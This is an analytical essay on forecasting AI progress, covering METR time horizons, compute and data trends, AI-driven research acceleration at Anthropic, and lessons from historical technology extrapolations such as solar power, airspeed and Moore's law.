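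Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Mowshowitz and others take METR's study of Anthropic as evidence that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. A lead for Anthropic could affect the estimate for the strongest models, but it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with themselves. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and he wants companies to compete in publishing such data.

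The last objection, that some real tasks are impossible, is the most damaging to a comparison at 80% success. Researchers sometimes ask for things that even a human expert couldn't do, while people have completed most of METR's tasks. Suppose 15% of real requests are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones, and with a slope of 0.6 its 80% horizon shrinks to a tenth of its length. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

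METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may describe its own researchers, who know the code. If so, the gap of 5 to 18 times that METR found between the two groups in its own software would reduce Naam's ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7. The comparison still supports Naam's main point, that nobody should read a METR horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI, but it doesn't establish that AI is 33 times less capable than the trend suggests.

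Whether the gap is growing matters more for forecasting than its size. A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, or a delay of about 18 months at METR's recent pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. The table's figures for 80% success support this. At 50%, however, the implied doubling time is about five months, slower than METR's recent 3.6 but faster than its long-run seven. Agents have become much better at tasks they used to fail, but only a little more reliable at easier ones.

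Two months of data is too little to show which of these rates will last. OpenAI also cautions, according to EconoTimes, that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now assign harder tasks, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

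Researchers rely on agents even though the agents' time horizon at 80% success is short. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 working days of agent time for each day of human work. The median researcher's daily use was worth more than $600 at list prices in August and $2,400 in October, although part of that rise may reflect a switch to more expensive models. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents. But very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

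Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, describes a similar division of labour, in which AI was automating some parts of AI research while people remained involved. Google found that research as a whole had not sped up significantly.

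## What drives the growth and how long it can last

Whether AI progress keeps its pace depends first on whether developers can keep multiplying its inputs, several of which outsiders can measure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard dated November 2026, has detailed public figures on computing power and its cost. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) gives growth rates for electricity and training text, taken from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index.

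### The inputs and their limits

| Input | Growth per year | When it may run short |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5-fold | when leading developers already use most of the world's AI chips, perhaps within a few years |
| Cost of training | 3.5-fold | around 2030, unless revenue keeps up |
| Computing power of new AI chips | 2.5-fold | already growing more slowly than training compute |
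| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | no agreed date |
| Electricity for training | 2-fold | no agreed date, but a very large site takes about two years to build |
| Training text | 2.8-fold | between 2026 and 2032 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | probably at least as fast as training compute | unknown |

Training compute is growing mostly because developers are spending more money on it. Costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power as the year before. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold annual growth, almost exactly the observed rate. On a logarithmic scale, bigger budgets account for about three quarters of the growth and better chips for the rest. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

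Revenue helps pay for this growth. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate, but a few months is too short to project from.

Training compute has been growing twice as fast as the supply of new chips. This is possible because, as Epoch AI points out, the leading developers still use less than half of the world's AI compute and can take a larger share. If one developer's training runs used 10% of the world's chips and both growth rates continued, that share would double every year and reach 100% in a little over three years. Well before then, the developer's training compute could grow only about as fast as chip production.

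Chip production could speed up, but companies' capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Even at the present pace, with computing power growing 2.5-fold a year and computing power per dollar improving by 49%, spending has to rise by about 68% a year. At that rate, it would reach nearly $8 trillion by 2030, or more than 6% of what the world economy produces today. Epoch AI thinks the current trends will probably continue through 2030. For them to continue much longer, AI would probably have to make the economy considerably larger.

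Data centres under construction give a guide to growth over the next few years. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes, takes about 2.1 years to build, so companies have already started on most of the very large sites that could open before 2029. The largest known today, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. That is a 2.5-fold increase in 14 months, while training compute would grow 6.5-fold over the same period if it stayed on trend. To maintain that trend, developers would have to link several sites, train for longer or use a larger share of a site for each training run.

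Electricity use grows more slowly than compute because chips are becoming more efficient. Still, if a site that draws one gigawatt now keeps doubling its power use every year, it will need 16 gigawatts in four years, about the output of 16 large nuclear reactors.

Text may be the first input to run out. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists an Epoch AI estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of high-quality text and that developers will exhaust them between 2026 and 2032. A training set of 30 trillion tokens that doubled every eight months would reach that limit in 27 months. But developers can use more compute to make up for a shortage of text, at least in programming and mathematics, where they can create new training material by having models attempt verifiable tasks and checking the results.

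Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Forecasters often combine compute and algorithmic efficiency in a single measure, effective compute, which is how much compute the older algorithms would have needed to match the newer model. Doubling both compute and algorithmic efficiency quadruples effective compute.

Developers keep their figures on algorithmic progress private, but Cotra (2026) offers a rough guide in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the rate of overall progress without faster growth in compute. Let c be the growth rate of compute, a that of algorithms, and m the required speed-up. Then ma + c = 2(a + c), so m = 2 + c/a. If m is between 2.5 and 3, algorithms contribute between one and two times as much as compute.

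### Why steady progress keeps getting more expensive

A common approximation is that ability rises with the logarithm of compute:

ability = A + B · log₁₀(compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute then adds the same amount, B, whether a developer's spending rises from $1 million to $10 million or from $1 billion to $10 billion. Progress is steady over time only while compute grows exponentially.

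Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year. If the fivefold yearly growth in training compute were the only cause, each tenfold increase in compute would add B = 14 / log₁₀(5), or about 20 points. Each year's 14 points would then cost 3.5 times as much as the previous year's, and about 525 times as much after five years.

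The table shows what would happen if compute grew more slowly. The last column assumes that METR's time horizon also depends on compute, and that its current doubling time of 3.6 months corresponds to fivefold growth in compute.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Index points gained per year | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold, the present trend | 14 | 3.6 months |
| 2.5-fold, the growth in new chip capacity | 8 | 6.3 months |
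| 1.49-fold, better chips on a fixed budget | 3.5 | 14.5 months |
| none | 0 | never |

If developers' share of the world's chips stopped rising, growth in the time horizon would return to roughly its pace before 2024. If their budgets also stopped growing, progress would slow to a quarter of its present rate but would continue until chips stopped improving. The time horizon would rise more slowly without levelling off, so an S-curve would describe it poorly for a long time.

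The table probably exaggerates the effect of compute. Training compute was already growing about fivefold a year before September 2024, but models without step-by-step reasoning gained only 6 index points a year. Something else must have added the other 8 of the 14 points a year gained since then. If only the 6 points depended on compute, a fall to 2.5-fold growth would cut progress to 11.4 points a year, not to 8. The true figure is probably between the two, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

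### Reinforcement learning as a one-off boost

Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate to explain the extra 8 points. The LessWrong forecast of a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 treats it as a temporary boost that fades once reinforcement learning takes up much of a company's compute.

The slowdown did not come in 2026. Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of 3.6 months in November. Growth in the Epoch index did not slow either. GPT-5 scored about 150 in August 2025, and a rise of 14 points a year would have brought the top score to about 168 by November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. A slowdown in reliability could be harder to see in these measures. In OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' work, the implied horizon at 80% success doubled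 only about every 19 months, though that estimate is very rough.

One year without a slowdown is weak evidence about whether the explanation is right, because the expected date of the slowdown depends on growth rates that companies do not publish. Suppose reinforcement learning used 1% of a company's training compute in September 2024 and could grow to 50%, while total training compute grew fivefold a year. If compute for reinforcement learning grew 25-fold a year, it would reach 50% in about 2.4 years, in early 2027. If it grew tenfold a year, it would take 5.6 years. Evidence from 2027 will therefore be more informative than evidence from 2026, though even that might not settle the question.

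A temporary speedup would also have a lasting effect. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months for two years and then went back to doubling every seven months, they would stay at about nine times the old trend. Forecasts based on that trend would put every later milestone nearly two years too late.

Further gains may also be possible after reinforcement learning stops growing so quickly. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, attributes the faster progress mainly to test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. Reinforcement learning taught models to use it well through long chains of reasoning. With ordinary methods, extra compute stops helping at about the largest amount the model used on any single task in training. Tillman reports that some recent models keep improving far beyond that point and expects developers to extend this with better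 handling of long contexts and teams of models working together.

Longer runs need chips too, but the supply of compute for them has been growing unusually fast. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Explaining time horizons by training data

Some analysts explain the trend in time horizons by what models have had the chance to learn. If a task is a series of n subtasks, and the model has a probability q of being unable to do each one, its chance of completing the whole task is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to one half when n is about 0.69/q. A model that fails on 2% of subtasks has an even chance at a task with 34 of them, and one that fails on 1% has an even chance at 69. Halving the failure rate doubles the time horizon, so exponential growth in the horizon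 means the failure rate is shrinking exponentially.

The failure rate would shrink in this way if it fell as a power of the amount of relevant training data while the data grew exponentially. By Stanford's figure, training text doubles every eight months. If horizons double every seven months, each doubling of text would multiply the horizon by roughly 2.2. If they double every 3.6 months, as they have recently, each doubling of text would have to multiply the horizon by roughly 4.7. There is no obvious reason why ordinary text would suddenly have become so much more useful. If data is the explanation, the relevant data is probably practice on verifiable tasks from reinforcement learning, which can grow much faster than text.

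If this account is right, progress in a field should depend on how much practice developers can give models in it. With enough compute, they can provide almost unlimited practice in software and mathematics, but not in medicine, negotiation or robotics. METR's finding that models do much worse at work requiring judgment is consistent with this.

The simple version does not fit individual models well, though. If every subtask were equally likely to fail, the horizon at 80% success would be about a third of the horizon at 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, so its 80% horizon would be 3.9 hours, but METR's fitted curve gives about 70 minutes. Tasks of the same length must differ greatly in how hard they are for AI, so a single failure rate can't describe a model's ability. The power law is also a trend that nobody has explained.

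### When AI research speeds itself up

All the limits above assume that people do the research. If AI models do a growing share of it, each improvement in AI can bring the next one sooner.

This feedback loop speeds up research, but further improvements also become harder to find. Let s be the factor by which research speeds up each time algorithms become twice as efficient, and let d be the factor by which the next doubling is harder to find. If one doubling takes time T, the next takes T · d/s. Growth is superexponential when s is greater than d, because each doubling is quicker than the last. It is exponential when s and d are equal, and slower than exponential when d is greater.

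For example, suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, and each doubling makes the next one 1.5 times as hard but also doubles research speed. The following doublings take 9 months, 6.75 months and about 5 months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would occur within four years, so some other limit must intervene. Research also requires experiments, which need compute. If that compute is fixed and matters as much as labour, doubling labour speeds research up only by a factor of the square root of two, or about 1.41. The doublings then take 12, 12.7 and 13.5 months, so growth slows slightly instead of accelerating.

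For a given difficulty of finding new ideas, whether progress accelerates depends on how much research depends on extra chips. Better algorithms may also reduce the computing power that experiments need, which would make acceleration more likely.

Some algorithms also work well only in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a new design improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. Much of what looks like algorithmic progress would then disappear if compute stopped growing. Davidson accepts that this counts against a feedback loop driven by software alone, but expects the effect to be small because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and compute does not grow enough in that time to distort the result much.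 Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

Cotra, who works at METR, estimates how much help from AI it would take to double the overall pace of progress. For this, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, that requires four to nine times as much research labour (the square of the speedup). Because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, Cotra guesses that Anthropic in late 2026 would need about ten times as much. This means each researcher would get ten days' work done every day, not that Anthropic would have ten times as many staff.

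Direct evidence on that figure is weak. Cotra says Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Controlled trials have become harder to run. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some programmers refused to take part, or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because they might have had to work without it. Others now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task a poor measure.

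### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of a feedback loop comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time researchers working at the company for eleven weeks from mid-August. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

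METR estimates that progress has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which gives a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks, and METR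 does not know how far it extends to messier work.

Readers can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, telling METR that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Readers would need these to judge whether the loop will keep accelerating. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety work and improving its models' abilities.

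A dispute over an earlier report shows how much the missing details can matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had already passed two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

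A less dramatic explanation of the faster progress is that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in November 2026, separates the Epoch index by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and its progress was roughly linear before and after.

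METR's lower figure for all developers is consistent with this reading. The reading could also be right even if total training compute did not grow faster, because a company can expand reinforcement learning by moving compute from other kinds of training. However, METR saw data on how Anthropic divided its training compute and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, so its judgment deserves some weight. The published evidence is not enough to decide between the two explanations.

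If reinforcement learning arrived late, Anthropic's progress should stay at its new speed or slow down, whereas if AI is doing more and more of the research, progress should keep speeding up. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. That forecast extrapolates from a single change in speed and holds only if s stays above d throughout. It also assumes that companies want to go as fast as they can, and Chan and Huamani note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down.

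### What forecasters expected in 2025

Even well-informed people did not expect a doubling so soon. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in scored forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert put the chance of this threefold acceleration at 20%, and the median superforecaster at 8%. Both groups thought that a large increase in the growth of physical compute was unlikely, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up.

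The gap nearly closed, with medians of 20.5% and 18%, when METR asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects. The superforecasters seem to have doubted mainly that AI would reach that level in time, but the survey had only eighteen participants, so this is only suggestive.

METR's figure for Anthropic is a twofold acceleration at one company over one year, measured on benchmarks, so it does not meet the survey's condition of a threefold acceleration in effective compute over two years. A two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by the start of 2027, so the pace would have to rise further almost immediately for the forecasters' threefold acceleration to happen in time.

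## How forecasts of exponential growth in other technologies have fared

Engineers and economists extrapolated the progress of other technologies long before anyone did so for AI. Arguments about the accuracy of these forecasts usually rest on a few famous cases, such as Moore's law or the airspeed record. Two papers offer better evidence because they applied the same forecasting methods to dozens of technologies and measured the errors.

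### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each year in the past, they fitted a formula to the data up to that year and compared its forecasts with the costs that followed. They tested six formulas, of which these are the simplest:

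- Moore's law, in a generalised form: cost falls by a constant percentage each year.
- Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936: cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles.
- Goddard's law: cost depends on how much the industry produces in a year, through economies of scale.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close. A formula that combined the two fitted past costs well but gave such poor forecasts that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The choice among the remaining formulas mattered little, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

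Moore's and Wright's laws perform alike because production tends to grow exponentially. Under Wright's law, cost = B · x^(−w), where x is cumulative production. If x grows as e^(gt), then cost = B · e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a yearly rate of wg. Solar modules, for example, became about 10% cheaper each year while production doubled roughly every three years, so each doubling cut the cost by about 26%.

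The two laws give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially. If growth in solar production slowed, Wright's law would predict that cost falls more slowly, while Moore's law would predict that it keeps falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to say which is right. The same uncertainty affects AI, where spending has grown so steadily that the trend alone can't show whether progress depends on time or on spending. Using both laws also gives little protection against error because, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), when one forecasts too much progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount.

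### How far a trend can drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They describe the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a random walk, each year's cost starts from wherever the previous year's ended, so shocks accumulate, whereas with an ordinary trend line the cost is expected to return to the line the year after a shock.

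A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes estimates μ by their average and extends it τ years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which no amount of past data can remove. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, or average growth rate. Its effect grows with each year of the forecast but shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. In longer forecasts, most of the uncertainty is about the growth rate.

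Real errors were larger than this, with a mean square about twice what the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to shocks that persist, so that one year of unusually fast progress tends to lead into another. They describe the persistence with a number θ, which changes the variance to

K² / (1 + θ²) · [−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²) · (τ + τ²/m)]

With θ set to 0.63, the formula matched the errors of 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. Each forecast used only six years of data and extended up to 20 years ahead. Longer records gave smaller errors, roughly as the formula predicts. There was some sign that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, but few records were long enough to test this.

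Their forecast for solar modules shows how the formula works. Over the 33 yearly changes on record, the logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.10 a year (μ = −0.10), and the yearly changes had a standard deviation of 0.15 (K = 0.15). The central forecast is that the logarithm of the price will be 1.7 lower in 2030 than in 2013, an 82% fall in price, with a standard deviation of 1.03. The probability that the price doesn't fall at all is about 5%, since the forecast would have to be wrong by 1.65 standard deviations.

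Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record. One of these was nuclear electricity. Its cost rose by about 14% a year in their data, and for decades experts underestimated its future cost in the United States roughly threefold. Farmer and Lafond's test therefore shows only how well trends extrapolate for technologies that turned out to keep improving, and forecasters cannot know in advance which technologies those will be.

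### The formula applied to a record as short as AI's

METR's time horizon rose from 2.4 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 27 hours in November 2026. That is 15.3 doublings in just under eight years, or one about every six months, so the horizon has roughly quadrupled each year. This makes m about 8 and the yearly drift ln 4, or 1.39. (The sign is positive because a time horizon improves by rising.)

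Eight yearly changes are too few to measure K well, but K can also be estimated from a technology's rate of improvement, since Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks. The two curves they fitted to this relationship give K values of 0.64 and 1.07 for AI. Both values are guesses, because AI's time horizon has improved faster than any technology in their data. The fastest of those was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months.

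The table uses the lower value of K. The outcome has an 80% probability of falling within the factor listed, above or below the central forecast.

| Length of record | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.5 | 6 | 58 | 2,000 |
| 8 years | 2.4 | 4.7 | 21 | 170 |
| 32 years | 2.3 | 4.2 | 13 | 55 |

The central forecast for two years ahead is about 430 hours, with an 80% range of 90 to 2,000 hours. With the higher K, the range widens to 30 to 5,800 hours. The length of the record makes little difference to forecasts one or two years ahead but matters a great deal at ten years, particularly for forecasts that extend only the fast pace of the past two years.

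These factors look less alarming as errors in timing. A factor of 4.7 is a little over two doublings, so the two-year forecast could be about 13 months early or late. The five-year forecast could be off by a little over two years in either direction. But the model treats slowdowns as random variation and includes no upper limit, so these ranges are too narrow if AI is approaching one.

### Solar power and the forecasters who expected a plateau

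The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has the best-known record of predicting too early that growth would level off. In early 2016, according to ScienceAlert, it projected that the world would add 50 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity a year. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that two years later, the IEA's baseline scenario had yearly additions falling to 90 GW by 2035. In 2025 the world added more than 600 GW.

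In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey describes how the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations, then forecast flat annual installations from there. Commercial forecasters also underestimated growth. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations not to exceed 120–125 GW through 2024, but they passed that level in 2020.

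Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland report in pv magazine that the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 were largely accurate on total energy demand. The underestimates were concentrated in renewable electricity, especially solar.

Extending an exponential trend has also overestimated growth. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades, and that at this pace it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They offered this as an illustration and warned that production departs from an exponential more readily than cost does. By 2025 solar produced just over 8% of the world's electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Electricity accounts for about 40% of energy use, so solar supplied around 3% of the total, compared with the 11% implied by the trend.

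Farmer and Lafond contrasted their extrapolation with an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar would generate 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar has grown more slowly than they extrapolated but faster than in the IEA scenario. Its output grew by 600 terawatt-hours in 2025, and if it keeps growing by that amount each year, solar will reach 16% in the early 2030s, nearly twenty years earlier than in the scenario.

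The plateau seems to have arrived in 2026. The IEA expects new solar to fall this year for the first time in over a decade, to 547 GW, 14% less than the 634 GW it now counts for 2025. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, attributes most of the fall to China, where a reform made solar producers sell at market prices far below what they used to receive. Several other large markets are also becoming saturated, and operators there must switch panels off for more hours to protect the grid. In August, BloombergNEF was still forecasting 649 GW for 2026, but by November it had cut that to 556 GW.

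In October 2025, the IEA had foreseen a slight slowdown, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that its new outlook has 3.6 terawatts of additions from 2026 to 2031. That averages 600 GW a year, so the IEA is again forecasting flat annual additions. If it is right this time, total capacity will keep growing, but by a steady amount each year instead of a steady percentage. A forecaster who predicts a plateau every year will eventually be right, so the IEA's critics have good reason to wait a few years before conceding.

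### Birth rates

The United Nations has also repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon level off, but in country after country they kept declining steadily. Astral Codex Ten notes that South Korea's decline may have ended in 2025, while those of Colombia and Chile continue.

A birth rate can't fall below zero, but we can't tell from that limit whether the decline will stop at 1.8 children per woman or at 0.8, and the difference is enormous for a country's future population.

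### Airspeed

The first official airspeed record, in 1906, was 41 km/h. In July 1976 a Lockheed SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft set a record of 3,530 km/h, which still stands. Between those dates the record doubled about every eleven years. Another fifty years at the same pace would have brought it to about 86,000 km/h, roughly twice the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity.

Somebody extending the line in 1976 could have seen that this was impossible for an aeroplane. But the trend ended at 3,530 km/h, well below the physical limit. The X-15, a rocket plane released from a bomber in flight, had reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, although air-launched aircraft don't qualify for the record. The trend ended because faster aircraft were very expensive and had few uses, and satellites could take many of the photographs that the SR-71 was built to take.

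### Clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it can take each second. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 megahertz in 1978 and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a doubling every 2.7 years. At that rate, chips would have exceeded 600 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest desktop processors that year reached about 6 gigahertz in short bursts.

For decades, smaller transistors needed less voltage, so engineers could pack in more of them and run them faster without the chip getting hotter. In the early 2000s, engineers could not keep lowering the voltage, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are switched off. Raising the clock speed then produced more heat than a computer could remove. Intel had expected the Pentium 4's design to reach 10 gigahertz, but in 2004 it cancelled a version that would have run at 4 gigahertz.

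Engineers could foresee that heat would limit clock speeds before their growth slowed. In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, warned that if chips kept developing in the same way, they would soon produce as much heat per square centimetre as a nuclear reactor. A curve fitted to clock speeds that year would have shown no sign of the coming slowdown.

### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, published his forecast in 1965 in a magazine article called "Cramming more components onto integrated circuits". The number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year, and Moore expected this to continue for at least ten years, raising the number from about 64 to 65,000. He had only a handful of data points. He later recalled that the industry managed about nine of the ten doublings.

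In 1975 Moore revised the forecast to a doubling about every two years from around 1980, because part of the earlier progress had come from using the chip's area more cleverly and little room for that remained. Caltech professor Carver Mead coined the term "Moore's law", according to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017).

Moore's revised forecast, that transistor counts would double every two years, did well. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Doubling every two years gives about 218 billion by 2024, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced that year, has 208 billion. His original rate of doubling every year would have given about 20 billion billion. Moore's success therefore depended on noticing that one source of growth was running out and lowering his predicted growth rate.

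What the numbers mean has also changed in some ways, despite the agreement. Blackwell is two chips joined in one package, because the machines that print circuits can't make a single chip that large. In 2015 Intel said its own doubling time had stretched to about two and a half years. Since clock speeds, the most advertised measure, stopped rising, extra transistors have mostly gone into doing many calculations side by side. That helps a great deal with graphics and training AI, but much less with programs that must run one step after another. AI chips still deliver more computing power per dollar every year, which is the trend that mattered most to AI developers.

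### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil generalised Moore's law into a claim about technology as a whole. In his account, each generation of technology helps people build the next, so progress is exponential and its growth rate also rises. He expects new methods to arrive in time to replace those that level off. He traced the growth in calculations per dollar back through transistors, vacuum tubes and relays to the electromechanical machines of 1900. In 2001 he concluded that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000.

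Nagy and colleagues and Farmer and Lafond both cite studies that support part of this, finding that computing improved faster than exponentially over long periods. But most of the technologies in their own data improved at a roughly constant rate, often only a few per cent a year, and those records give no reason to expect every technology to accelerate.

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* makes predictions for specific years, so they can be scored. In 2010 he marked 147 of his own predictions for 2009, counting 127 (86%) as correct or essentially correct and three as wrong. Stuart Armstrong, who later co-wrote *Sigmoids behaving badly*, had the 2009 predictions marked independently by volunteers, who found about as many right as wrong. Armstrong also split the book's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers judged most of them false.

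Getting half of such specific predictions right after ten years is respectable. Kurzweil's own score is higher largely because he marked generously. Many predictions said that something would be common, and he gave credit when it merely existed. The decline in accuracy between 2009 and 2019 is consistent with errors accumulating over time.

Some of the misses concern the hardware curve. Kurzweil expected $1,000 of computing in 2019 to match the human brain, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. A graphics card at about that price performed roughly 10^14, about 200 times fewer, even in low-precision arithmetic. Other misses concern how people would use computers. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking, but most kept typing even after good speech recognition arrived.

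### Why some trends lasted and others stopped

Each improvement in transistors and solar panels made them cheaper and brought in new buyers, whose money paid for the next improvement. Wright's law describes that loop. In aviation, each increase in speed cost more than the last and appealed to fewer customers. Many buyers wanted faster clock speeds, but heat limited further increases, and chip designers found another way to satisfy those buyers.

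The cases also suggest that trends in cost are more reliable than trends in quantity. Solar modules can keep getting cheaper after the grid can use no more midday power. By this reasoning, growth in AI developers' budgets is more likely to slow than the fall in computing costs is.

People who correctly predicted the end of an exponential trend could usually say what would cause it and roughly where it would happen. Gelsinger, for example, had a figure for heat. The IEA and the UN, by contrast, had only a general belief that trends level off, and they assumed the levelling off would start immediately. But this pattern was identified in hindsight from half a dozen cases, and someone with different examples could probably find a different one.

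The larger problem is the choice of examples. Solar became famous because the forecasts were so wrong, and airspeed because its growth stopped so abruptly. Trends that slowed gradually, roughly as experts expected, attract less attention. Alexander's solar example dates from May 2026, six months before the IEA reported that installations were falling.

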